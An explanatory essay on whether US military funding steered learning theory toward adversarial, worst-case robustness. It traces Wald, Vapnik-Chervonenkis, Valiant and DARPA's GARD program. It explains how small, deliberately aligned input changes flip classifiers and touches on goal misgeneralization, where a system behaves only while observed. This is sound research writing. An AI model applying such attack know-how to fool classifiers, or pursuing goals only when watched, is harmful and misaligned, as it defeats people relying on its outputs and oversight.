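# Whether Defense Funding Steered Learning Theory Toward Worst-Case Robustness

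## What the claim says and the theory needed to judge it

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a program trained on examples will do well on new cases. Much of it consists of worst-case guarantees, which are proved bounds that hold for every case in a stated set, such as every possible source of data or every small change to an input. Work on small changes to inputs grew rapidly after 2013, when researchers found that they could make accurate image classifiers fail by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. An input altered to cause such a failure is called an adversarial example. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites a conservative estimate of more than 8,000 papers on the subject by 2024.

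One explanation for so much interest is military money. US defense agencies have funded AI research since its early days, they need systems that hold up when an enemy is trying to break them, and so, the explanation goes, they pulled theory toward proofs against adversaries at the expense of other questions. That is really four claims:

1. Defense agencies wanted guarantees against adversaries.
2. Their money changed what theorists studied.
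3. As a result, theorists gave less attention to ordinary generalization (how well a trained model does on new data from the same source as its training data) and to learned goals (what a trained system in fact pursues, as distinct from what its training rewarded).
4. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, was worse off for it.

No author seems to argue all four together. They belong to different literatures, and evidence for one does not support the others. A solicitation, meaning a funder's published call for proposals, can nearly establish what an agency wanted. But steering means that the agency's money led grantees to do more of this work than they otherwise would have, and a solicitation cannot establish that, because they might have done the same work anyway.

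Even if defense funding did steer learning theory toward worst-case robustness, it may not have displaced work on generalization, since a growing field can add robustness researchers without losing anyone who works on generalization. A shortage of generalization theory might also have done little harm to alignment research, if the missing theory would not have helped or if the robustness work taught something useful about what models learn. And even if the funding did not steer the field, theorists may have neglected learned goals for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon.

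### Risk, training error and uniform convergence

von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set out the standard framework. Some fixed but unknown probability distribution produces pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as a photograph and y is its correct label. A model f takes x and returns a label. A loss function scores the answer, most simply 0 for right and 1 for wrong. The true risk of f is its expected loss over everything the distribution could produce:

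R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody knows the distribution, but a researcher can compute the training error, which is the average loss on the n examples at hand. In von Luxburg and Schölkopf's usage, a model generalizes well when the two numbers are close, which is a weaker property than accuracy. For example, a model that errs on half its training examples and half of all new examples generalizes well in this sense.

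Training error and true risk can also be far apart. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is −1 below one half and +1 from there up. A classifier that memorizes the training examples and answers +1 to every other input has a training error of zero, but its true risk is one half, the same as random guessing.

The training error misled because training picked the model that fit the data. For a single model fixed in advance, training error is rarely far from true risk. Hoeffding's inequality says the probability that they differ by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and a gap of 0.05, that is about 1.3%. This guarantee does not apply to a model chosen after looking at the data. The classical remedy, called uniform convergence, is to require that training error be close to true risk for all the models that training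 could have picked, at once. For a class of m models, the bound grows by a factor of m. With 1,000 candidate models, 1,000 examples and the same gap, it exceeds 13, which is useless as a bound on a probability. With 2,000 examples, it drops to about 0.09.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who founded this theory, proved that picking the model with the lowest training error leads, with enough data, to the lowest true risk available in the class if and only if uniform convergence holds. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe this condition as one about worst-case behavior over all the functions a learning machine could choose. The condition involves no adversary. It involves the worst case because the analyst does not know in advance which model training will select.

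### Three kinds of worst case

An adversary enters with robust risk. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the central object of their method for training resistant networks:

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x, y, f and the loss are as before, and δ is a change to the input, such as a number added to each pixel. The size of that change, ‖δ‖, is measured by a fixed distance, often the largest change to any single pixel, and cannot exceed ε. The maximum is the loss under the allowed change that raises it most for a given input, and the expectation E averages that loss over ordinary data. Mądry and colleagues read the formula as two nested problems, in which the attacker finds the maximum and the trainer chooses f to make the average small.

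When ε is zero, robust risk equals true risk. Robust risk can never be lower than true risk, because the allowed changes always include making no change, so a model with low robust risk must also be accurate on ordinary data. But a model can be accurate on ordinary data and still have very high robust risk, as the worked example below shows.

Certified robustness, a related idea, is a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's answer. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a model that returns the same label for every input meets the definition on all of them, even though it is useless as a classifier.

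The third kind of worst case ranges over sources of data. It belongs to the PAC model ("probably approximately correct"), the standard account of what a program can learn from examples. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes PAC's main result for problems in which the class contains models with error arbitrarily close to zero. The learner uses the best method available, and an opponent then chooses the data distribution. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, if the class has a finite VC dimension, and otherwise does not shrink to zero. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the models in the class can label in every possible way.

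Bousquet and colleagues object that PAC theory lets the opponent choose a new distribution for every sample size n, whereas in practice the source stays the same while the learner collects more data. They write that "real-world data is rarely worst-case." Suppose that one unusual kind of example turns up with probability p, and that a learner gets this kind wrong until it has seen one. Its expected error after n examples is p(1 − p)ⁿ. For any fixed p, this learning curve falls exponentially; with p = 0.1 and n = 100, the error is already below three in a million. An opponent who can pick p afresh for each n will choose p near 1/n, which makes the error about 0.37/n, or roughly 0.4% at n = 100. PAC theory describes only the upper edge of the whole family of curves, which falls much more slowly than any single curve. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) applies the same distinction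 to a problem in economics.

| Worst case over | What an opponent could choose | What stays as it is | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data distributions | The source of the examples | The learning method | PAC learning |
| Models in a class | Which model to compare on training error and true risk | The source of the examples | Uniform convergence |
| Changes to an input | The perturbation δ, separately for each input | The model and the source of the examples | Robust risk, certified robustness |

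Textbook bounds often combine worst cases over distributions and over models, because they hold for every model in a class whatever the source of the data. People confuse the three kinds of worst case partly for this reason and partly because the criticisms of them sound alike. Theorists fault PAC bounds as too pessimistic to explain practical learning, and they fault uniform convergence for similar reasons, but neither criticism concerns tampering with inputs. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) explains that uniform convergence bounds cover every hypothesis in the class instead of only the one that training produced.

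The difference matters greatly for the claim about defense money. An agency worried about an enemy who doctors images has an obvious reason to fund work on input changes, but no comparable reason to fund work on uniform convergence, which offers no protection against doctored images. Evidence of military interest in adversarial examples therefore does little to explain why Vapnik-Chervonenkis theory or the PAC model took the form they did. Bousquet and colleagues, who criticize the PAC model, still credit it with "a clean and compelling mathematical picture", and that may be enough to attract a mathematician.

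Even for input changes, the research matches military needs less closely than it appears to. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defending against small perturbations had mostly studied toy games with no link to a specific security concern. Their example of a real attacker is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get it past an automated filter. The change need not be imperceptible, because cropping the picture or filming a television screen works and viewers tolerate the result. Gilmer and colleagues expressly exempted the wider literature that treats learning as a game against a worst case, so their criticism does not apply to worst-case theory in general.

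Five years later, Mangal and colleagues took up the same doubt and asked whether the problem deserved the resources academics had spent on it. They concluded that it did, because resistance to small perturbations is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, even if real attackers have other options. This is a reasonable defense of the research, but a funder who cared only about battlefield security might still have asked for something else.

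### A classifier with 10,000 weights

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers according to the score's sign. Suppose it has 10,000 weights, each of size 0.01, and someone changes every coordinate by 0.01.

Each change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If all 10,000 changes push the score the same way, they move it by 1.0. If the direction of each change is random, most of them cancel, and the typical movement is 0.0001 multiplied by the square root of 10,000, which is 0.01. With the same classifier and the same size of change per coordinate, aligned changes therefore move the score a hundred times as far as random ones typically do.

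Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a general formula for the worst case. Changing each coordinate by ε can move the score by εmn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average size. This shift grows in proportion to n even though no coordinate changes by more than ε. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than worst-case changes by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of coordinates. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the comparison to nonlinear models.

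A theory of the worst-case effect, 1.0, does not also explain the typical effect of random changes, 0.01, because the first depends on the sum of the sizes of the weights and the second on the square root of the sum of their squares. Replacing the 10,000 small weights with a single weight of 1 and 9,999 zeros leaves the typical effect of random changes at 0.01 but reduces the worst-case effect from 1.0 to 0.01. The two classifiers therefore can't be told apart by their response to random noise, though someone who knew only their worst-case figures would wrongly expect that response to differ.

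Ordinary error depends instead on where the scores of real data fall. Fawzi and colleagues give an example that can use the same weights. The task is to distinguish square images containing one vertical line from those containing one horizontal line. The vertical images are also brighter by a tiny amount a in every pixel, and the horizontal ones are darker by the same amount. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels and compares the total with a threshold makes no mistakes. For images of 100 by 100 pixels, it has 10,000 weights, each equal to 0.01. With a = 0.001, every vertical image scores +0.1 and every horizontal image scores −0.1.

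The classifier's true risk is zero. Random changes of 0.01 per pixel move its score by about a tenth of the amount needed to flip the answer, and the chance of a flip is below one in 10²¹. But its robust risk at ε = 0.01 is 1, the highest possible, because an adversary can flip the answer on every image with a uniform change of just over 0.001 per pixel. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives a method for exactly reversing any linear score, which here requires a change of 0.002 per pixel.

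The effect also occurs with real images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%. They also tested defenses on a neural network that classified all ten digits. Without a defense, the network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. After training on images with random noise, it misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, whereas training on adversarial examples reduced the rate to 17.9%.

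So a classifier can make no errors on ordinary data and still fail completely against an adversary, and an explanation of the failure need not explain the perfect score. But the line classifier suggests that studying the failure can help us understand what a model has learned, since its weakness shows that it depends on brightness and ignores the direction of the line. Fawzi and colleagues compared it with a more flexible classifier on four-pixel images. The flexible classifier also made no errors, but it captured the line's direction, and changing its answer required visibly turning the line. The difference between the two classifiers therefore showed up in their adversarial robustness but not in their error rates.

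### Learned goals

A dog whose owner scolds it for climbing on the sofa may learn to stay off the sofa, or only to stay off it while the owner is in the room. Both lessons produce the same behavior while the owner is there, and since the scolding happens only then, it cannot favor one over the other. The difference shows when the owner goes out. What the dog learned to avoid is an everyday analogy for a learned goal.

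The brightness classifier and an image model that Mangal and colleagues use as an illustration are simpler examples of the problem this dog shows. The image model has learned to associate tennis balls with the label "dog" and so misjudges a picture of a cat. Both rely on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training. But a classifier gives only one answer, while goals belong to systems that act over many steps. The direct evidence about goals comes from experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

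Neither theory above accounts well for learned goals. Ordinary generalization concerns new data from the same source as the training data, which for the dog means more evenings with the owner at home. Both lessons would give low true risk on those evenings. Robust risk covers departures from the training data, but only those that are small by some fixed measure of distance, and an empty room is not a small change from an occupied one. Ordinary generalization and learned goals are separate subjects, and a complete theory of the first could still leave open what the dog learned. The claim about defense funding treats them as one neglected subject.

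### The funders

The agencies in question are part of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The US created DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. Its program managers define their own programs and set the direction for the researchers they fund. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $4.322 billion across all fields. Two of its programs are directly relevant to the claim, GARD, which is about defending machine learning against deception, and AIQ, which is about mathematical guarantees for AI.

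The Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research make grants to individual university scientists. Since 1985 they have also jointly run the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which funds larger teams. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), the latest round drew 451 preliminary papers and led to 20 awards, averaging $7.5 million each over five years.

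The call for that round, the Office of Naval Research's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2025), lists 22 topics, from fungal networks to materials for hypersonic flight. About half a dozen concern AI or machine learning, and no topic title mentions adversaries, robustness or guarantees. One recent list cannot show what the offices wanted when the robustness literature was forming. But the call credits the program's success to close management by program officers and their "active role in providing research guidance", which shows that the offices can also influence research after choosing the topic.

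Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) report in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that the Department of Defense accounted for 41.2% of federal research and development spending in 2022, and that less than a tenth of its share went to basic and applied research. That small fraction still matters to the universities that receive it. By the paper's figures, Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the department.

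Widder and colleagues gathered 7,187 documents from defense solicitations issued between 2007 and 2023 and read a selection closely. They found calls for "basic research" that nonetheless steered proposals toward military uses. They also found that agencies wrote calls around what researchers were already offering, and they call this two-way relationship "mutual enlistment". Their reading is interpretive and does not measure how common either pattern is. But if they are right that influence runs both ways, a close match between a solicitation and the papers that follow it is weak evidence of steering, because the agency may have taken the idea from the researchers.

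## The historical record: worst-case theory before deep learning

DARPA's programs on deceiving and certifying machine learning began only after researchers found adversarial examples in 2013. Theorists were judging methods by their worst case long before that, so those programs can't have started the practice. Earlier military funding might have, since the American and Soviet armed forces spent heavily on mathematics during and after the Second World War. The work to examine is Abraham Wald's statistics, Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory of uniform convergence, and the PAC model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

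### Wald's minimax rules

Wald trained as a geometer in Vienna and took up economics there when he could not get an academic post. He reached the United States in 1938 and a year later published a paper that Freeman (2008), in *Abraham Wald*, considers possibly his finest in mathematical statistics. Wald treated estimating a quantity and testing a hypothesis, which statisticians had seen as separate problems, as choices of a decision rule, which turns data into a decision. A rule's risk, or expected loss, depends on the true state of the world, which the statistician doesn't know, and usually no rule has the lowest risk in every state. One of Wald's solutions was the minimax rule, whose highest risk across those states is as low as possible.

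Suppose a statistician flips a coin 100 times to estimate its chance p of landing heads, and the loss is the square of the error. The usual estimate, the fraction of heads, has a risk of p(1 − p)/100, which peaks at 0.0025 for a fair coin. The minimax estimate adds 5 to the number of heads and divides by 110, and its risk is about 0.0021 for every p. (Wald proved in 1939 that minimax rules have constant risk under certain conditions.) The minimax estimate has a lower maximum risk, but for a coin that lands heads a tenth of the time, the usual estimate has a risk of only 0.0009. A statistician who mostly flips lopsided coins would do better with the usual estimate.

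Private money funded this paper. Wald was a fellow of the Carnegie Corporation from 1938 to 1941, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*. Collier's *Columbia. Promotions and Memorial Minute for Abraham Wald* recounts that the statistician Harold Hotelling had arranged the grant that brought him to Columbia University. The idea may have come from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, published in 1928 in a paper on parlor games, but Freeman notes that scholars disagree about how much Wald owed to it.

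The war interrupted Wald's work on decision theory. He joined Columbia's Statistical Research Group, which worked on military problems. There he developed sequential analysis, a way of inspecting goods that allows testing to stop early when the evidence is clear. *Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005) gives the example of inspecting ammunition. After testing each item, the inspector takes the probability of the results so far if the lot is bad and divides it by their probability if the lot is good. Testing stops when this ratio crosses an upper or a lower limit.

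Suppose a good lot has 1% defective items and a bad one 5%, and the inspector tolerates a 5% chance of rejecting the good lot and a 10% chance of accepting the bad one. Wald's formulas give limits of 18 and about 0.105 for the likelihood ratio. Each defective item multiplies the ratio by 5, and each sound item multiplies it by 0.9596. The inspector therefore rejects the lot if the first two items are defective and accepts it if the first 55 are sound.

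The government kept this work secret until after the war, and its catalog lists the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development as an author of Wald's *Statistical hypotheses. Sequential tests of statistical hypotheses* (1945). So the military paid Wald, but mainly for sequential testing rather than minimax theory. The inspection plan limits the chance of error for every good lot and every bad lot, which is a kind of worst-case guarantee, but it was valuable because it reduced the average number of items the inspector had to test.

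Wald returned to decision theory after the war and tied it more closely to games. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) proved theorems about two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and then applied them to statistics. The statistician chooses a decision rule, and an imaginary opponent chooses the true distribution that maximizes the rule's risk. His 1950 book discussed this connection at length.

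The reasons Wald gave for extending the theory were mathematical, though a sponsor preparing for a real opponent might well have liked this picture. Wald's earlier results had required the set of possible distributions to be compact, which roughly means that the set is bounded and includes its limits. He thought this condition might not be too restrictive in practice, but he called removing or weakening it "highly desirable from the theoretical point of view."

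Military patronage is easier to see among the people who took up Wald's ideas. David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick, who published *Theory of Games and Statistical Decisions* in 1954, had both worked at RAND, a research organization that then served mainly the US Air Force. Blackwell spent summers there studying duels, in which each player must decide when to fire. The Office of Naval Research was the leading federal sponsor of university science before the National Science Foundation opened in 1950. Military money may therefore have helped the game-theoretic style spread. But the Office funded so much university science that it would have supported many statisticians whatever their approach, so a naval grant from those years is weak evidence that the Navy preferred minimax. Freeman credits the severe mathematical character of American statistics largely to Wald and his student Jacob Wolfowitz.

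### Vapnik and Chervonenkis in Moscow

Vapnik and Chervonenkis created the theory of uniform convergence in the Soviet Union, so American agencies did not pay for it. They began working together in 1962 at what is now the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) reports that the pair's first problem involved no probability. One of N decision rules is correct, and a teacher wants to show the fewest labeled examples needed to rule out the others. The pair hoped the number of examples would grow like the logarithm of N, as the number of weighings does in counterfeit-coin puzzles.

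Identifying the correct rule among N candidates can take as many as N − 1 examples. Suppose that N − 1 of the rules each answer yes at only one point, different for each rule, and that the correct rule always answers no. Each example then eliminates at most one wrong rule. Vapnik and Chervonenkis regarded this as a failure of their approach, and in 1963 they turned to statistics.

They now assumed that the examples came at random from a fixed source. A rule with a true risk above κ labels l random examples correctly with probability at most (1 − κ)ˡ. With N rules, the probability that at least one such bad rule makes no mistakes is at most N(1 − κ)ˡ. To keep it below η, it is enough that

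l ≥ (ln N − ln η)/κ

With 1,000 rules, a risk limit of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, 231 examples suffice.

Colleagues thought the N was unnecessary because they overlooked the difference between a rule fixed in advance and one chosen to fit the data. Chervonenkis told one of them, Yakov Khurgin, that a person who meets someone at random in Moscow is unlikely to meet a syphilitic, but that the chance is much higher at a venereal clinic. He said that looking for the best rule was like going to the clinic. Khurgin objected that the pair were demanding uniform convergence, and Chervonenkis agreed. According to Gammerman and Vovk, this was the first use of the term in this setting.

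The formula fails for infinite classes, such as all the straight lines that could divide a plane. In 1966 Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by counting labelings instead of rules. Their growth function is the largest number of ways a class can label any l points. For rules that label every number above some threshold "yes", ten distinct points allow 11 of the 1,024 possible labelings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class's growth function either equals 2ˡ for every l or grows no faster than a power of l. The chance that any one labeling misleads falls exponentially as l increases, and in the latter case the number of labelings grows too slowly to offset this, so uniform convergence follows.

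This result is distribution-free because the growth function is a maximum over all sets of points, so it limits how many ways the class can label the examples, whatever their source. Bottou points out in *In hindsight* that the founders' three-page announcement of 1968 also contained a necessary and sufficient condition that depends on the distribution. This condition uses the average logarithm of the number of labelings, while the distribution-free result uses the maximum number. The distribution-free theorem became better known, and it has the practical advantage that researchers can apply it without knowing the distribution. The founders also wrote in the announcement that uniform convergence "is necessary in the construction of learning algorithms," a reason for wanting it that has nothing to do with enemies.

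The institute had military patrons. A history published by the Institute of Control Sciences (2009) describes wartime work against mines and torpedoes, and later work on missiles and on Project 705, a class of highly automated nuclear submarines. Vadim Trapeznikov, the institute's director from 1951 to 1987, led the submarine work. During the war he had also directed the automation of cartridge inspection. According to the institute's anniversary history, *Институт проблем управления* (2014), by the end of 1942 he and a colleague had put into production machines that rejected faulty large-caliber cartridge cases. Wald was working on military inspection in New York at about the same time.

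But the institute also worked on airline reservations, steel-tube mills and apartment exchanges, and the applications recorded for Vapnik and Chervonenkis are mostly civilian. The Institute of Control Sciences' *Vladimir N. Vapnik* highlights medical diagnosis and the mapping of ore deposits. Chervonenkis's first project there was a light organ for a trade fair in London. None of these histories mentions a military customer for the uniform convergence work. This doesn't prove there was none, since Soviet researchers could not write freely about secret projects.

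According to Gammerman and Vovk, Vapnik and Chervonenkis were able to work on pattern recognition because Trapeznikov liked his laboratories to compete. Mark Aizerman's laboratory at the institute had started on the subject first, and Trapeznikov let Aleksandr Lerner's laboratory, where the two men worked, take it up as well.

Trapeznikov helped them again when leading mathematicians did not. The pair had hoped that Andrei Kolmogorov, the country's foremost probabilist, would present their announcement to the Academy of Sciences. Kolmogorov passed it to Boris Gnedenko, who told them that their work was not statistics. Trapeznikov presented it instead, and the journal moved it from probability theory to cybernetics. An institute with large defense projects thus supported a theory that the mathematical establishment had turned away. The military may have indirectly helped make the work possible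 without influencing its form.

### Valiant's model

Valiant, a computer scientist, studied computational complexity, which concerns the time and memory that problems require. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), he asked which concepts a machine could learn in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. His definition requires one procedure to work for every concept in a class and every distribution of examples. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the procedure must produce a program that never classifies a negative example as positive and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive examples. The user can make h as large as desired, but a larger h increases the running time.

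Valiant used an urn of marbles to show how a guarantee can hold for every distribution. The urn contains S types of marble in unknown proportions, and the aim is to draw enough marbles that the types drawn make up all but a fraction 1/h of the urn. He proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws achieve this with probability above 1 − 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. As long as the unseen types make up at least 1% of the urn, each draw has at least a 1% chance of revealing a new one, and this can happen only ten times. The proof doesn't depend on the proportions, so the guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses them.

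Valiant's demand for polynomial time and his insistence on covering every case clearly come from complexity theory. Cryptography gave him evidence about what machines cannot learn. Some ciphers may stay secure even when an attacker can choose messages and see them encoded. A program that learned the encoding function from those examples would break the cipher, so if such ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently. The military has long been interested in codes, but in this argument the learner is the attacker, and nobody is tampering with the learner's data.

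Valiant required teacher and learner to agree on nearly all natural inputs, but wrote, "Their behavior on unnatural inputs is irrelevant." His definition therefore offers no more protection against doctored images than uniform convergence does.

Valiant's acknowledgement lists one grant, from the National Science Foundation. Soon afterward, Pitt and Valiant acknowledged civilian support and an Office of Naval Research grant whose number dates it to 1985. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues then connected Valiant's model to the VC dimension. They acknowledged a 1986 Office of Naval Research grant for two of the four authors and National Science Foundation support for the other two. The Navy therefore helped pay to connect the Moscow theory with the American one, but only after both existed.

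### The reaction against worst-case analysis

Computer scientists judge algorithms by their worst case in many areas that involve neither an enemy nor learning. One example is the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs (problems of getting the most out of limited resources). George Dantzig devised it in 1947 while working for the US Air Force, which used it for planning without a guarantee that it would always be fast. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which a common version takes exponentially many steps, but people kept using the method because it was usually quick. In this case the concern about the worst case came from mathematicians rather than the military customer, which was content with good typical performance.

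Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation in 2001, which they called smoothed analysis. An opponent chooses the input x, and then chance disturbs it slightly. If T is the running time, the quantity of interest is

max over x of E[ T(x + noise) ]

Spielman and Teng proved that, for a version of the simplex method, the expected running time after small random changes to the input is polynomial even for the worst starting input. This holds because a little noise usually turns a bad input into one the method can solve quickly. Robust risk instead averages over natural inputs and takes the maximum over small changes to each one. Small changes help the simplex method avoid its worst inputs, but they can make an image classifier fail.

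Tim Roughgarden gathered many such alternatives under the name "beyond worst-case analysis" in a 2020 book covering linear programming and clustering as well as machine learning. This breadth suggests that learning theorists took much of their habit of worst-case analysis from computer science at large. A worst-case bound is attractive there because it requires no assumption about which inputs will turn up, and because it still holds when one algorithm becomes part of another. This weakens the case that the military had a special influence on learning theory, but does not rule out military influence altogether, since defense agencies were also major sponsors of American computer science.

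### Priority and cause

Wald developed minimax rules before the grants of the 1980s, and Valiant required success on every distribution before the DARPA programs of the last decade, so that funding can't have led to either choice. But we can't tell from the dates what would have happened without defense funding. Wald's 1939 paper already contained Bayes rules, which minimize average risk under assumed probabilities for the possible states of the world, and the 1968 announcement from Moscow contained a condition for a single distribution. Sponsors who liked guarantees could have helped the worst-case versions become more prominent than these alternatives without having invented either. The historian Paul Forman argued that military money redirected American physics after the war, and a similar argument about learning theory would be consistent with every date given here.

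Valiant had civilian funding for his 1984 paper and naval funding soon afterward, which allows a small comparison. Before the Navy's grant, he required learning to succeed under any distribution, and Pitt and Valiant still described that requirement as the strength of the earlier results. In this one case, the Navy funded a theorist who was already doing worst-case work, though the grant may have allowed more of that work or attracted others to it.

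## Program documents: what defense agencies asked researchers to do

Solicitations are better evidence of what defense agencies wanted than the Navy's grant to Valiant, which does not show what the Navy hoped to get from it. Solicitations do not show, however, whether the money changed anyone's research.

### Defense calls from 2007 to 2023

Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's public grants database, of which 9,292 came from the Department of Defense. They kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 defense documents. They made these searchable, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to follow programs from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. Their reading was interpretive, so we can't use it to determine what share of the calls concerned robustness, or whether that share rose after 2013.

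Their evidence that researchers influenced agencies, the academic side of "mutual enlistment", is mostly about timing. They followed MURI and two other recurring programs and found that techniques appeared in the calls shortly after becoming prominent in academic research. For example, a 2017 MURI call mentioned deep learning, and a 2024 topic was entirely about generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes imitations and another is trained to detect them. In a program for social scientists, officials revising a 2013 call changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of a then-popular algorithm.

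The 2024 example is weak support for "shortly after", since researchers had introduced generative adversarial networks ten years earlier. But academics still came first, and a wave of calls about adversarial examples after 2013 could likewise mean that the agencies were following the field.

Widder and colleagues also found a formula they call "one small problem". An agency praises a technique, names an obstacle to using it in military conditions, and asks for research to remove the obstacle. For deep learning, the obstacle was often fragility. A 2018 MURI topic referred to deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several calls even forbade proposals that relied on the technique. A 2020 topic, "Adaptive and Adversarial Machine Learning", said that machine learning had improved effectiveness but that tiny perturbations could easily defeat deep learning. A 2021 topic criticized deep learning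 for offering few guarantees about behavior.

These passages support the claim that defense agencies wanted guarantees and resistance to attack, but how much they wanted them is harder to judge. For fiscal year 2018, the Office of Naval Research listed 24 MURI topics on behalf of the three services, and no title mentioned adversaries or robustness. For fiscal year 2020, it listed 26, and only one title did, the Army's "Adaptive and Adversarial Machine Learning". Titles are a crude measure, since officials can raise fragility in the text of a topic about something else, as they did in 2018. Still, someone who read only the quotations about fragility would probably overestimate how much of these programs dealt with it.

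Widder and colleagues write that until about 2020 the military considered deep learning "wholly unsuitable" for its problems. That may be true of the three programs they followed, but DARPA called deep networks the state of the art in a 2018 solicitation. They also say they aim more to trace how obstacles to military dominance become research problems than to attribute intent to officials or academics. Their paper is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon set out to change learning theory.

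### DARPA's program on deception

In February 2019, DARPA made the clearest request for work on adversaries. In *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*, program manager Hava Siegelmann complained that researchers had "rushed ahead" with machine learning while paying little attention to its vulnerabilities. The document gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign and doesn't stop.

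The solicitation, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), followed six days later. DARPA wanted a theory of "defensible" AI, a testbed for comparing defenses, and defenses that would work against whole categories of attack. It asked theorists to work on at least one of four problems: measuring "robust generalization", finding what makes a system vulnerable, determining which situations a defender can handle, and calculating the tradeoffs of defense. It hoped for performance bounds that depended explicitly on the kind of attack and the defender's resources.

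DARPA described GARD's subject as "a rapidly proliferating field of research" in which researchers had already proposed dozens of attacks and defenses, and it thought the attackers were winning. It also mentioned theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep networks may be inevitable. GARD may have enlarged the field, but by DARPA's description the field was already growing quickly before the program began.

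DARPA's list of work it would not fund included general robustness to noise, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never arise by chance. The brightness-based line classifier fits this reasoning, since random changes almost never fool it but an adversary always can. DARPA therefore deliberately chose to fund research on attacks and leave random noise to others. Elsewhere in the call, however, it says it also wants systems that withstand the disturbances of real-world operation, which is in tension with the exclusion.

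DARPA also excluded work on military systems and military data, because it regarded GARD as basic research. It excluded game theory as a subject in its own right, though teams could borrow its methods where relevant. This is surprising for a program concerned with opponents, and it suggests that DARPA was not simply looking for more theory in the style of Wald.

DARPA was also dissatisfied with the worst-case guarantee that theorists liked best. It praised adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples, for resting on a principled definition and for covering every attack within a size limit. Its main objection was that the limit applies only in one "predetermined metric". A network trained to withstand a slight change to every pixel has no such protection against a sticker on a street sign, which changes a few pixels greatly. A year earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had made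 much the same complaint about research on small perturbations.

DARPA's GARD call complicates the claim that defense money steered theorists toward worst-case robustness. If GARD's theorists had done exactly what DARPA asked, they would have moved away from norm-bounded perturbations, the size-limited changes that define robust risk. To the extent that they kept studying these perturbations, they were following their own conventions more than DARPA's stated wishes. But the call also kept the older approach relevant, because DARPA named adversarial training as an example of the baseline that new defenses had to beat.

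The program's terms gave DARPA some leverage over what its theorists wrote, which is a plausible way for funding to change researchers' output. DARPA counted publishable papers as progress and wanted at least one from each theory team to address the program's test scenarios. In the second phase, it asked that at least two papers offer general results to the research community.

DARPA may just as plausibly have selected researchers who were already interested in the subject. A University of Maryland team promised the GARD program defenses with "certifiable guarantees" and a better theory of vulnerability. According to Maryland Today, the university's news site, the theoretical part would build on earlier research by two team members, Tom Goldstein and John Dickerson. They were evidently interested in the subject before this award, and DARPA had good reason to pick people like them.

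### How DARPA scored the defenses

DARPA planned to judge GARD's defenses mainly by two scores, both calculated from the accuracy of a system in different conditions. Let N be its accuracy with no attack and no defense, and P its accuracy under attack with no defense. B is its accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defense, and M its accuracy under the same attack with the new defense. The scores are:

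Defense Figure of Merit: DFOM = (M − P)/(N − P)

Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense: DIBD = (M − P)/(B − P)

DFOM is the fraction of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores, so a perfect defense scores 1. DIBD compares the new defense's gain with the baseline's gain, and a score above 1 means the new defense improves on the baseline.

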